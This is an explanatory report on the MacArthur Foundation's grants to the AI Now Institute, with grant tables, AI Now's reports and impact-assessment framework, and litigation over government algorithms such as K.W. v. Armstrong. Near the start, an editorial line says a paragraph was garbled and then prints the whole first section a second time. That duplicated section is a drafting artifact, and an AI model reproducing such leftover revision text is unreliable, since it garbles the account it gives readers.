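# MacArthur Foundation Grants to the AI Now Institute, 2016–2026

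## The foundation, the institute and the list of grants

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, based in Chicago, is one of the larger private grantmaking foundations in the United States. Its 2024 *Return of Private Foundation*, an annual filing with the US tax authorities, shows assets of about $9.3 billion. Its stated mission is building "a more just, verdant, and peaceful world", and its programmes range from climate and criminal justice to local news. Its interest in artificial intelligence (AI) grew out of older work on technology and the public interest. In January 2017, Eric Sears explained the foundation's reasoning in *Understanding the Public Interest Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Sears, 2017). He wrote that AI was starting to augment or replace human decisions in many fields, and that without philanthropic money the resulting problems, such as bias against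 disadvantaged groups and threats to civil liberties, would probably not be fully considered. By then, MacArthur had already funded one event by the people who later founded the AI Now Institute.

The AI Now Institute is a policy research organisation that studies the social effects of AI and the companies behind it. It began as a public symposium called "AI Now", chaired by Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research Group, at New York University (NYU) on 7 July 2016. NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) says that the Information Law Institute and the White House presented the event together. The AI Now Institute names the White House science and technology office and the National Economic Council as the event's government partners. A year later, the organisers held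 a second symposium at the MIT Media Lab, still under the name "AI Now Initiative", according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017).

NYU celebrated the institute's launch on 15 November 2017, with Crawford and Whittaker as founders and new members of the engineering faculty, and six of the university's schools as partners, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. The group was already using the name on 18 October, when the AI Now Institute (2017) published its second annual report, which credited MacArthur's support. The institute therefore dates from 2017, but MacArthur's first funding arrived before it was founded. The institute has operated independently of NYU since mid-2022 and is now a separate charity that takes no money from corporate donors.

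### The seven awards

MacArthur has made or announced seven awards for AI Now's work, and their terms differ. General support is money a grantee may spend on any of its work. MacArthur also calls it "flexible support" in its recent records. A project grant pays for one stated activity, such as a workshop.

The named recipient of the grants also varies. A US charity with 501(c)(3) tax status can receive foundation grants directly, while a group without that status can use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers grants on the group's behalf. The Gund Foundation's *The Role of Fiscal Sponsors* notes that new nonprofits often use one while they wait for the tax authorities to recognise them. In 2025 AI Now's sponsor was Aspiration, a San Francisco organisation that hosts several technology projects. Before that, AI Now was one of NYU's own research centres and had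 no separate legal existence. In both cases the larger organisation received the grant.

| Year | Length | Amount | Legal recipient | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 4 months | $25,000 | New York University | 2016 AI Now Symposium |
| 2017 | 4 months | $10,000 | New York University | 2017 AI Now Symposium |
| 2017 | 4 years 3 months | $1,500,000 | New York University | General support |
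| 2018 | 1 month | $15,000 | New York University | One workshop on litigation over algorithms |
| 2019 | 5 months | $40,000 | New York University | Two further workshops, in the US and the EU |
| 2025 | 1 year | $300,000 | Aspiration | Flexible support, as AI Now builds its work on AI, national security and geopolitics |
| 2026 (announced 12 February) | Not stated | $2,000,000 | Not stated | To help scale work on national security and AI |

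The first five rows come from the MacArthur Foundation's *New York University* page and the sixth from its *Aspiration* page. These pages publicly list the foundation's awards to each organisation. The last row is based on a press release.

The five awards through NYU total $1,590,000, and the general grant makes up 94% of that. The other four total $90,000, of which $35,000 went to symposia and $55,000 to workshops.

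The $1.5 million award averaged about $353,000 a year over its 51 months, but MacArthur did not pay it evenly. The foundation's tax return for 2018 lists a $1,000,000 payment to NYU "in support of the AI Now Institute", which is two thirds of the award. The return also lists a separate $500,000 payment to NYU. The two payments add up to $1.5 million, but nothing else suggests that the second was part of the award. It is listed with a different NYU address and no stated purpose, and MacArthur was funding other work at the university in those years. It is unclear when AI Now received the remaining third.

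The 2025 award brings the total in MacArthur's grant lists to $1,890,000. About 95% of this, $1.8 million, was general support, which AI Now could use as it chose. The 2025 award was $300,000 for one year, slightly less than the yearly average of the 2017 grant, even before adjusting for inflation.

The 2026 award of $2 million is larger than the previous six combined. Like the 2025 award, it concerns national security, and MacArthur has not said whether it includes the $300,000 already given. The total is $3,590,000 if it does and $3,890,000 if all of the $2 million is new money. The higher figure seems more likely, because the announcement's phrase "will receive" suggests a new grant.

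The last paragraph above contains a garbled sentence, so here is the whole section again, complete and corrected. It replaces the text above.

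## The foundation, the institute and the list of grants

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation is a large private grantmaking foundation in Chicago. Its *Return of Private Foundation* for 2024, an annual filing with the US tax authorities, shows assets of about $9.3 billion. Its stated mission is building "a more just, verdant, and peaceful world", and its programmes range from climate and criminal justice to local news. Its interest in artificial intelligence (AI) grew out of earlier work on technology and the public interest. In *Understanding the Public Interest Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Eric Sears (2017) explained the foundation's reasoning that AI was starting to augment or replace human decisions in many fields, and that without philanthropic money the resulting problems, such as bias against disadvantaged groups and threats to civil liberties, would probably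 not be fully considered. MacArthur had already paid for one event by the future founders of the AI Now Institute when Sears wrote this in January 2017.

The AI Now Institute is a policy research organisation that studies the social effects of AI and the companies behind it. It began as a public symposium called "AI Now", held at New York University (NYU) on 7 July 2016 and chaired by Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research Group. NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) describes the day. The AI Now Institute names the White House science and technology office and the National Economic Council as the event's government partners. A year later the organisers held a second symposium at the MIT Media Lab under the name "AI Now Initiative", according to the AI Now Institute's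 *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017).

NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* reports that NYU celebrated the institute's launch on 15 November 2017, with Crawford and Whittaker as founders and new members of the engineering faculty, and six of the university's schools as partners. The group was already using the name on 18 October, when it published its second annual report and credited MacArthur's support (AI Now Institute, 2017). The institute therefore dates from 2017, but MacArthur's first funding came before it was founded. The institute has operated independently since mid-2022, and is now a charity in its own right that takes no money from corporate donors.

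### The seven awards

MacArthur has made or announced seven awards for AI Now's work, on different terms. General support, which MacArthur also calls "flexible support" in its recent records, is money a grantee may spend on any of its work. A project grant pays for one stated activity, such as a workshop.

The legal recipient varies too. A US charity with 501(c)(3) tax status can receive foundation grants directly. A group without that status can use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers grants for it. The Gund Foundation's *The Role of Fiscal Sponsors* notes that new nonprofits often use one while they wait for the tax authorities to recognise them. AI Now's sponsor for the 2025 award was Aspiration, a San Francisco organisation that hosts several technology projects. Before that, NYU received the grant in a slightly different role, as the university where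 AI Now was a research centre.

| Year | Length | Amount | Legal recipient | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 4 months | $25,000 | New York University | 2016 AI Now Symposium |
| 2017 | 4 months | $10,000 | New York University | 2017 AI Now Symposium |
| 2017 | 4 years 3 months | $1,500,000 | New York University | General support |
| 2018 | 1 month | $15,000 | New York University | One workshop on litigation over algorithms |
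| 2019 | 5 months | $40,000 | New York University | Two further workshops, in the US and the EU |
| 2025 | 1 year | $300,000 | Aspiration | Flexible support, as AI Now builds its work on AI, national security and geopolitics |
| 2026 (announced 12 February) | Not stated | $2,000,000 | Not stated | To help scale work on national security and AI |

The first five rows come from the MacArthur Foundation's *New York University* page and the sixth from its *Aspiration* page. These public pages list the foundation's awards to each organisation. The last row is based on a press release.

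The five awards through NYU total $1,590,000, and the general grant is 94% of that. The other four total $90,000, of which $35,000 went to symposia and $55,000 to workshops.

The $1.5 million award averaged about $353,000 a year over its 51 months, but MacArthur did not pay it evenly. The foundation's tax return for 2018 lists a payment of $1,000,000 to NYU "in support of the AI Now Institute", which is two thirds of the award in one calendar year. It is unclear when AI Now received the remaining third. The same return lists a separate $500,000 payment to NYU, but nothing except the amount suggests that this was the rest of the award. That entry has a different NYU address and no stated purpose, and MacArthur had other grants running at the university.

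The 2025 award brings the total in MacArthur's grant lists to $1,890,000. Of this, $1.8 million, or about 95%, was general support, which is not tied to a single activity. The 2025 award of $300,000 for one year was slightly smaller than the yearly average of the 2017 grant, even before adjusting for inflation.

The 2026 award of $2 million is larger than the previous six combined. MacArthur has not stated whether it includes the $300,000 awarded in 2025, which also concerned national security. The total is $3,890,000 if the 2026 award is all new money, or $3,590,000 if it includes the 2025 award. The announcement's wording, that AI Now "will receive" the money, suggests a new grant and so the higher total.

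### The $2 million announcement

The MacArthur Foundation announced the $2 million as part of $10 million in "aligned" grants. Foundations make these grants from their own money in support of Humanity AI, a coalition of US foundations that plans to spend $500 million on AI and society over five years. MacArthur named eight recipients, whose grants add up to the full $10 million. AI Now's grant is the same size as those to the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics (LSE), and larger than the other five. The date is consistent with LSE (2026), which announced its own $2 million from MacArthur on 12 February.

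MacArthur did not state the length, start date or legal recipient of AI Now's grant. Searches found no grantee page under AI Now's own name on the foundation's site, so the figure comes from the press release.

AI Now itself is the most likely recipient of the $2 million. Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, a commercial directory entry and not an official record, dates the institute's tax-exempt ruling to June 2025. Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* is better evidence. It records a $367,500 grant made directly to "AI Now Institute Inc" in November 2025, so by February 2026 AI Now no longer needed a sponsor to receive foundation grants. By the end of July 2026, MacArthur had also added two other 2026 awards to its list of grants to Aspiration but not the $2 million, which again suggests that the money went to AI Now directly.

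It is just as uncertain whether the grant is general support. *Technology in the Public Interest*, MacArthur's page for its technology programme, states a preference for general operating support "whenever possible", and AI Now says its funding is generally not tied to specific projects. But MacArthur named a subject for this grant and did not call it flexible. The subject alone does not settle the question, because the 2025 award also had one and was described as "flexible".

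The total excludes a further $500,000 that AI Now received in May 2026 from Humanity AI's pooled fund, which holds money that several foundations combine and award together. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists MacArthur among the coalition's ten founding partners. Some of the $500,000 may have come from MacArthur, but published information is not enough to work out how much, and counting it all would credit MacArthur with other foundations' money.

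### How to read MacArthur's records

MacArthur files each award under the organisation that legally receives it, which is ordinary practice. Bush Foundation's *Fiscal sponsorship information*, for instance, says that when a group uses a sponsor, "the fiscal sponsor is the grantee and receives the funds". A search for a grantee called "AI Now" can therefore miss most of the awards, because five are listed on NYU's page and one on Aspiration's.

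NYU's page lists 23 awards going back to 2000, worth about $13.1 million in all, and AI Now's five make up 12% of that. The largest, $5 million in 2013, went to a research network on open government. Several later awards look like AI Now's but are not. MacArthur gave NYU's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law $250,000 in 2021 and $500,000 in 2024, partly to plan a network on AI in the criminal justice system. That centre co-sponsored the 2018 workshop with AI Now, so its grants would be easy to mistake for AI Now's, and including them would inflate the total by $750,000.

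The grant lists show the full amount of an award in a single year, while the tax returns show what the foundation paid out each year. Adding the $1,000,000 payment from 2018 to the $1,500,000 award from 2017 would therefore count the same money twice.

MacArthur's lists also give only a year and a length for each award, so readers have to work out the dates themselves. The Ford Foundation gives the months. It approved a $250,000 grant, *Core support for AI Now Institute's Policy Research Program*, in August 2019. The grant, which Ford also filed under NYU, ran from September 2019 to August 2021.

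This hardly matters for the small grants, because each paid for particular events, but it affects when the $1.5 million grant ended. That grant lasted 4 years and 3 months, so it probably ended between late March 2021 and late March 2022, shortly before AI Now became independent. This range assumes that the grant began in 2017, but MacArthur does not explain whether the listed year is the year of approval or the year the grant began. Ford's 2019 grant started a month after approval, and a similar lag on a late-2017 approval would push the end date a little past March 2022.

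No MacArthur award to AI Now is known for 2020 to 2024. The institute still had the general grant for the first part of that period, so it was without MacArthur money for less time than the gap in the list. That time was between just under three years and just under five, depending on when in 2021 or 2022 the old grant ended and when in 2025 the new one began. This assumes the list is complete. If AI Now used a different fiscal sponsor at some point after leaving NYU, an award from those years would be listed under that sponsor's name and would not appear on either of the two pages.

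## Symposia and the $1.5 million general grant, 2016–2021

### The two symposia

MacArthur's first two grants for AI Now's work, $25,000 in 2016 and $10,000 in 2017, each went towards one meeting. At both meetings, about a hundred invited experts spent a day in closed-door discussions and then joined a free public programme in the evening.

The 2016 symposium was the last in a series of workshops that the Obama White House used to collect views on AI. Google Open Research and Microsoft Research, where the two chairs worked, also supported it, according to Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). The topics were inequality, labour, healthcare and ethics, and the AI Now Institute sent the experts primers on them beforehand. NYU Law reports that panellists discussed consent to the use of data, footage from police body cameras and AI's effect on income gaps. City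 and federal officials also spoke, including Alicia Glen, then a deputy mayor of New York, who said that AI could promote equity but could also discriminate without anyone intending it, as GeekWire reported. AI Now then published its first annual report, which summarised the discussions and made recommendations for research and policy.

The second symposium took place at the MIT Media Lab on 10 July 2017, according to the MacArthur Foundation. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz et al., 2018), an AI Now report, gives the same date, and *AI Now Initiative Symposium on July 10th, 2017* (Wright, 2017) announced the event that June. Some accounts wrongly date the symposium to November 2017, the month the institute launched at NYU. A press release of 18 October described that launch as upcoming (AI Now Institute, 2017).

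The 2017 meeting covered rights and liberties, labour and automation, bias and inclusion, and ethics and governance. Vecchione (2017) recalls in *AINow Symposium Recap* that the organisers asked each guest to think about a set question before coming. MacArthur gave $10,000 for the one-day event and was one of three supporters that the AI Now Institute thanks, along with the MIT Media Lab and the philanthropic AI Ethics and Governance Fund.

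### Four research areas and three annual reports

The $1.5 million award in 2017 was for general support, but MacArthur's description lists four areas of work: bias and inclusion, labour, rights and liberties, and safety and critical infrastructure. AI Now's publications from these years fit these areas unevenly, and some fit more than one.

Rights and liberties has the most publications. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) lists three from that year that fit this area: the framework for algorithmic impact assessments, a toolkit to help advocates understand government algorithms, and a report on court cases, *Litigating Algorithms*. *Algorithmic Accountability for the Public Sector* followed in August 2021, by which time the MacArthur grant may already have ended. On bias, AI Now published *Disability, Bias, and AI* in November 2019. Both publication dates come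 from the AI Now Institute's *Our Research Areas*. The closest match for labour is *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), a map and essay about the human work, data and natural resources behind an Amazon Echo speaker.

Safety and critical infrastructure received the least coverage. *Anatomy of an AI System* touches on it by tracing a physical supply chain, but none of these publications is mainly about safety. The 2017 annual report had a chapter on ethics and governance instead. AI Now had not formally dropped the subject, as it listed safety and infrastructure among its core areas in 2018. General support allows this kind of shift in focus, and MacArthur had no obvious grounds for complaint.

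The annual reports cover all four areas, mostly by surveying other people's research and then making recommendations. In *AI Now 2017 Report*, Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) argued that the debate about mass unemployment was missing a change already under way. Researchers estimated that machines could take over about a third of most workers' tasks, but that few whole jobs would disappear soon. Meanwhile, employers were using software to hire, track and evaluate people, who often did not know how it judged them. Judges were using proprietary risk scores in bail and sentencing decisions, which could entrench old biases and make them harder to examine.

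The first of the report's ten recommendations drew on these worries about public power. It called for core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, to stop using "black box" systems. Campolo and colleagues used the term more broadly than usual, to include any system used without review or validation, whether the agency bought it or built it, and not only software too complex to understand. At a minimum, they wanted such systems to be open to public auditing, testing and review. An agency could therefore keep its software if it let outsiders examine it, which is a milder position than the press release's call to "immediately cease" using black boxes. As examples of what can go wrong, the release cited ProPublica's finding of racial bias in an algorithm that courts used to predict reoffending, and Pittsburgh researchers' finding that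 a system for sorting pneumonia patients missed a major risk factor.

Most of the other recommendations were for companies and the AI field. Companies should test systems for bias before release and keep monitoring them afterwards, and the field should keep better records of where training data comes from.

Whittaker and colleagues asked more of governments in the 2018 report. They described a growing "accountability gap" between the people who build and profit from AI and the people it harms. Their examples included the US immigration agency ICE, which had altered its risk assessment software to recommend detention for every immigrant in custody, and a British voice recognition system, meant to detect immigration fraud, that led to thousands of cancelled visas and to mistaken deportations.

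Their first recommendation was to give existing regulators more power over AI in their own fields. They doubted that a single national AI safety body would know enough about health, education and policing to regulate all of them well, and cited the Federal Aviation Administration as a model of a specialised regulator. They wanted strict laws on facial recognition. They asked companies that sell software to governments to waive trade secrecy, and technology companies to adopt policies protecting workers who refuse projects they think unethical. They also recommended more funding for litigation over AI, which MacArthur was already supporting on a small scale through AI Now's workshops.

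The 100-page *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) covers employers' use of AI to control workers, AI's effect on the climate, and facial and affect recognition. Affect recognition is software said to read emotions or character from a face. The 2018 report had already called its scientific basis weak. In a short note that appears to be about the 2019 report, the MacArthur Foundation singles out the use of affect recognition in hiring, where it produces biased results because people's expressions vary more than the software allows for.

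The 2017 report had four authors, the 2018 report ten and the 2019 report sixteen. Author counts are only a rough measure of staff size, but they suggest that AI Now grew quickly in the first years of the grant.

### Algorithmic impact assessments

The call to end black boxes did not specify what a proper public review would involve. In April 2018, Reisman and colleagues proposed a framework for algorithmic impact assessments, in which a public agency publicly reviews software that it uses or plans to use to make or guide decisions about people, which they called an "automated decision system". Their main model was the environmental impact statement, which US federal agencies prepare before they approve major projects. They conceded that these statements had not solved environmental problems, but thought that they had made agencies more sensitive to the environment and the public better informed.

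One of their examples is the New Orleans police department. The data analysis company Palantir gave the department its software for free, under a licence from February 2012. Because the software was a gift, the city council was less likely to notice it than an ordinary purchase. In February 2018 a journalist revealed that the police had been using it for predictive policing, and within weeks the mayor's office decided to let the contract expire. Reisman and colleagues discuss the case only briefly, but one can work out what each step of their framework would have required.

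The department would have begun by publishing its definition of an automated decision system. The EU's data protection law defines profiling in terms of individuals, so a definition copied from it would miss software that predicts where crime will happen. The framework therefore suggests language for policing that also covers tools that forecast crime trends and recommend where to send officers. The definition was also meant to be narrow enough that an agency would not have to assess its spell-checker.

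Next, the department would have disclosed the Palantir system, along with its purpose, its reach, any internal rules for its use and a timetable. This step would have mattered most in New Orleans, because the framework applies to every system before deployment, including gifts and systems bought with grants.

The department would then have had to assess the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, explain how it would deal with them, and talk to residents before the formal consultation. The assessment should cover people as well as code, since officers' choices affect the data that goes into such a system and what happens because of its output. The department would have published a detailed version for experts and a plain summary for everyone else.

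The last part of the initial disclosure is a plan for outside researchers to examine the system after deployment, for example within six months. The authors thought that researchers often would not need the source code if they had inputs, outputs and basic information about the algorithm. For many systems, they would also need the training data or a record of past decisions. The agency would keep a public log of who had access, and affected communities could suggest researchers they trusted.

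All of this comes before the agency makes its final decision. The public then comments, and anyone who thinks the agency has hidden a system or assessed it badly can complain to an oversight body or go to court. A successful challenge could stop the agency from using the system. Finally, the agency repeats the assessment at regular intervals, with two years suggested. If New Orleans had started in February 2012, it would have renewed its assessment in 2014 and 2016, and the next renewal would have been due in February 2018, the month the story broke.

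Reisman and colleagues argued that this process would have led to a more rigorous review in New Orleans, and possibly an outright rejection of the software. That is plausible if the department had complied. But the framework relies on agencies to declare their own systems, and residents can only challenge a failure to disclose if they find out about the system some other way, as they did in New Orleans from a journalist. The framework would require every agency to publish a definition even if it believed it had no such systems, but this would mainly help with honest mistakes and do little against an agency that wanted to keep a system secret.

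The authors themselves raised several other objections, including that companies would claim trade secrecy. They replied that the existence of a system, its purpose and the results of an assessment are unlikely to be valuable commercial secrets, and that agencies should require companies to waive secrecy over testing and bias before signing a contract. This seems right for ordinary purchases, where the agency can take its money elsewhere, but an agency has less leverage over a company that is giving its software away.

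Another objection was that outside audits could become what they called "an unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, while in-house auditors might be lenient with the agencies that employ them. Their suggestions included a government-wide oversight office and payment for external auditors. They did not estimate the cost of either, and both depend on legislators for funding.

Social harm is also hard to predict. Reisman and colleagues gave an example from environmental assessment. In Corpus Christi, Texas, officials failed to foresee that a planned highway would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and residents later won a settlement worth millions of dollars. Reisman and colleagues hoped that public comment would catch such errors. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* argues that people decide what counts as an "impact" at the same time as they decide who is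 accountable for it, so it matters who takes part. In AI Now's framework, the agency writes the first draft of both the definition and the assessment. Residents can respond to and challenge both, but they start from the agency's account of the problem.

Canada is the clearest case of adoption, though there is little evidence connecting it to AI Now. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) reports that the Canadian government requires its agencies to complete a checklist-style algorithmic impact assessment when they use algorithms. The paper cites Reisman and colleagues as one source of the general idea, along with earlier work by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who had proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing in 2017. It does not trace Canada's rule to either. The checklist format also differs from what AI Now had in mind, since Reisman and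 colleagues had warned that without oversight their assessments could become a box for agencies to tick.

### How much of this was MacArthur's doing

No public record ties the $1.5 million to any particular publication. AI Now credited only MacArthur for funding the 2017 report, but MacArthur made both a symposium grant and the $1.5 million grant that year, and AI Now did not specify which one it meant. The MacArthur Foundation's *AI Report Recommends Stronger Ethical Safeguards* introduces the 2018 report's recommendations with "Supported by MacArthur", and the foundation's later note calls AI Now "MacArthur-supported". Both phrases describe the institute, which is more accurate than saying that MacArthur paid for the reports.

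The impact assessment framework names no funder. It thanks Eric Sears for comments, presumably the same Eric Sears who explained MacArthur's interest in AI in January 2017. If so, the evidence that the foundation's staff helped with the framework is stronger than the evidence that the foundation funded it.

Several others funded AI Now's work in the same years. The Ford Foundation gave $250,000 in 2017 and another $250,000 in 2019. Luminate, founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar, may have given as much as MacArthur or more. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Now Institute* lists two Luminate grants of $1.5 million each, both dated 1 January 2017. One entry is probably a duplicate, and the date may be a placeholder for the year. The figure also needs some caution because it comes from a secondary source.

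The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund also supported AI Now. The wider initiative awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees between 2017 and 2022, according to an evaluation by Caribou Digital (2022). The amounts AI Now received from the Fund, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and corporate funders are unknown. InfluenceWatch lists Microsoft Research, the AI company DeepMind, and Melinda French Gates's investment and philanthropic company, Pivotal Ventures, among AI Now's past supporters.

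AI Now may also have received support that was not recorded as grants. The 2017 and 2018 reports list Crawford and Whittaker as affiliated with Microsoft and Google, respectively, as well as AI Now. If the companies were still paying their salaries, they were covering part of the institute's costs. NYU presumably contributed office space and administrative support.

MacArthur's share of the budget is therefore unknown, but the known grants give a rough upper limit. Its five awards through NYU make up 76% of its and Ford's combined funding. Adding one Luminate grant of $1.5 million lowers this share to 44%, and adding two lowers it to 31%. The true share is lower in each case, because these totals leave out other funders. If the Luminate figure is right, MacArthur paid for less than half of AI Now's work in these years.

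Even knowing MacArthur's exact share of AI Now's budget would not show what difference the money made. Without it, AI Now might have published the same reports with fewer staff, dropped some of them, or found another donor. The length of the grant is probably the best argument for giving MacArthur more credit than its share suggests. Ford's 2019 grant lasted two years, while MacArthur committed money for more than four, starting in the year the institute was founded. A commitment of that length can allow a new research centre to hire people, though AI Now has not published anything showing which posts the grant paid for.

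## Workshops on challenging government algorithms in court, 2018–2019

The MacArthur Foundation supported two litigation workshops with project grants to AI Now of $15,000 in 2018 and $40,000 in 2019. The use of these grants is easier to trace than that of the general grant, which could have paid for almost anything AI Now did. The foundation named the workshops in its descriptions of both awards. AI Now Institute's *Current Strategies for Litigating Government Use of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a summary of the first workshop, credits MacArthur's support, and so does the report on the second. The foundation also named the events funded by its symposium grants, but the symposia had several supporters, while AI Now credited only MacArthur with funding the workshops.

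The size and timing of the funding fit the meetings better than the reports. A one-month award of $15,000 probably did not pay the staff who published a report three months later, so the general grant or another funder may have paid for the writing.

### The first workshop

AI Now held the first workshop at NYU Law on 22 June 2018, with the law school's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Lawyers who had challenged government algorithms explained how they chose whom to sue, how they got information about the algorithms and what they would do differently. Public defenders, legal aid lawyers, civil rights groups and academics attended. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), published that September, calls the event the first US workshop to compare such lawsuits across different areas of law.

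One session covered Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. In Arkansas, a system that allocated home care misjudged the needs of patients with cerebral palsy or diabetes. The problem emerged only when a lawsuit opened the code to inspection. The assessment framework failed to identify these conditions, and the software also had coding errors, so correcting the code alone would have left some patients with too little care.

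In Washington, DC, a public defender had challenged a test that courts used to predict violence by young offenders. The test had been in use since 2004, but only two studies supported it, one 20 years old and the other an unpublished master's thesis. The judge excluded the test under the Daubert standard, which requires expert evidence to have a sound scientific basis. The session on DNA covered software that assesses how well a suspect's DNA matches traces from a crime scene. Laboratories must often pass tests of their biology, but the speakers said their software often goes untested for bugs.

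The Houston teachers' union had sued over software from the company SAS that rated teachers by their students' test scores. The school district first used such ratings to set bonuses and later to punish teachers. SAS treated the method as a trade secret and let the union's expert examine it only under tight restrictions, but he could not interpret it. This secrecy helped the union's case because teachers could not contest their scores without being able to check them. The 2018 report says the union won the right to go to trial on this point, while AI Now's 2019 report says the court ruled for the teachers. The 2018 wording is more precise because permission to go to trial is not a final judgment.

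### K.W. v. Armstrong

The Idaho case, also on the workshop's programme, shows how such a system can fail. The plaintiffs were adults with developmental disabilities who qualified for institutional care but chose to live at home or in the community. The state set each of them a yearly budget for care. In July 2011 it sent notices of cuts, and it later refused to disclose the formula, calling it a "trade secret", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho. The ACLU of Idaho represented the plaintiffs in a suit filed in January 2012.

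The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) of the US District Court for the District of Idaho explains the formula, which was essentially a spreadsheet. An assessor visited each person and filled in a form of about six pages on needs such as feeding, mobility and toileting. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before further adjustments. Participants then had to plan a year's care within the final amount.

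The state had built the formula from its own records for 2009 and 2010, which contained many errors. It started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many others had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody, or impossible entries such as a $24 million budget for one person. The state's statistical software could use only 733 records, or 21% of the original set. The court put the loss at 66%, which is correct only if measured from the records left after the first discards. The state argued that the sample was still large enough. Judge Lynn Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and poor quality control.

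The plaintiffs argued on behalf of about 3,600 participants that the formula improperly reduced some budgets, that the notices did not explain the cuts, and that people had no fair hearing beforehand. They based these arguments on due process, the constitutional requirement that government act fairly before taking away something a person is entitled to. Sixteen named plaintiffs also claimed that the cuts put them at risk of having to move into institutions. The court stopped the cuts while the case continued. In 2014 it extended this protection to everyone in the programme, which restored an estimated $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* (2014).

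In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits. The state's own staff estimated that the formula gave too little to as many as 10% or 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people. Hundreds of people could have had too little even though, as the state pointed out, the average participant spent less than their budget. The state had never checked how many budgets were too low. It had also abolished a human review that used to raise 62% of the budgets reconsidered. This figure probably overstates the formula's overall error rate, since people with low budgets had the most reason to want a review.

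The appeals process did little to correct these errors. To get a higher budget, a participant had to show a need related to "health and safety", a term no rule defined, and the state gave no reasons when it refused. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and anyone who helped them appeal often had to work unpaid. A few points on the assessment's scales could change a budget by thousands of dollars, but the state barred participants from using the assessment booklet at hearings, partly to protect the publisher's copyright.

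The court gave the state 90 days to file four plans:

- to let participants see the relevant parts of the booklet and use them in appeals
- to secure a suitable representative for each participant before confirming a cut
- to define "health and safety" and the evidence needed to prove it
- to improve the formula and test it regularly

Winmill left the two sides to redesign the formula, although their experts disagreed about how to fix it. He also rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the budget limits were discriminatory on their face, and declined to rule that any cut would automatically create a serious risk of institutionalisation.

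The parties settled later in 2016, and the state agreed to replace the formula, aiming to finish within two years. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the state chose an assessment whose publisher would not release the user's manual. The court ruled that participants must be able to see the manual in some circumstances, and the publisher then stopped working with Idaho. The state had also decided on its own to delay the new system, and it missed a court deadline of June 2022. In March 2025 Winmill held the state in civil contempt, though he thought the decision was close, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. After thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

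The state still had no fair replacement for the old formula by November 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho. In the meantime, participants keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011, as the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare explains in *About the KW Lawsuit*.

### The second workshop

AI Now and the NYU centre held their second workshop in June 2019, and MacArthur staff attended. *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019) followed up on the earlier cases and found that several victories had been partial or short-lived. Arkansas replaced its algorithm after losing in court, but the new assessment found about 30% of participants ineligible, even though the eligibility criteria had not changed and their health had not improved. The Washington judge had limited his ruling to one defendant and then left the juvenile court, where other judges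 went back to ordering the test. SAS was marketing its teacher ratings abroad.

The Idaho case also helped people in Oregon, which had programmed a 30% cut in hours of care into its assessment tool. A disability rights group sued in April 2017. Richardson and colleagues write that the state, "faced with the Idaho precedent" and without a legal justification for the cut, quickly agreed to restore the hours.

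Many of the new cases were about people whom software had wrongly flagged or who could not find out how the authorities had used it. In Michigan, one system wrongly cut off food assistance to more than 19,000 people by matching them to outstanding warrants, and another falsely flagged more than 40,000 for unemployment fraud. In New Orleans, Kentrell Hickerson learned only after his conviction that police had been using Palantir's software, which AI Now had cited in arguing for algorithmic impact assessments. He asked for a new trial, but the judge refused after prosecutors said the software had played no part in his case. The workshop also covered SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, and an Illinois lawsuit over a theme park that took a 14-year-old's thumbprints without proper consent.

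Willie Allen Lynch's case in Florida shows how hard it can be to challenge a facial recognition match. In 2015, undercover officers in Jacksonville bought $50 of crack cocaine from a man they knew only as "Midnight", and one of them secretly photographed him with a phone. An analyst ran the picture through a system that could search more than 33 million photos. The system returned five possible suspects, giving Lynch one star and the others none. Nobody knew how reliable the stars were. The analyst sent the officers only Lynch's details, and they arrested him.

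Lynch's defence was mistaken identity. He found out about the software only when his side questioned the analyst before trial. A court sentenced him to eight years in prison. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors should have given him the other photos under the Brady rule, which requires them to disclose important evidence that favours the accused. The appeal court ruled against him because he could not show that the other men looked like him or that the photos would have changed the verdict. He could hardly show either without having the photos. Florida's Supreme Court declined to hear the case in July 2019.

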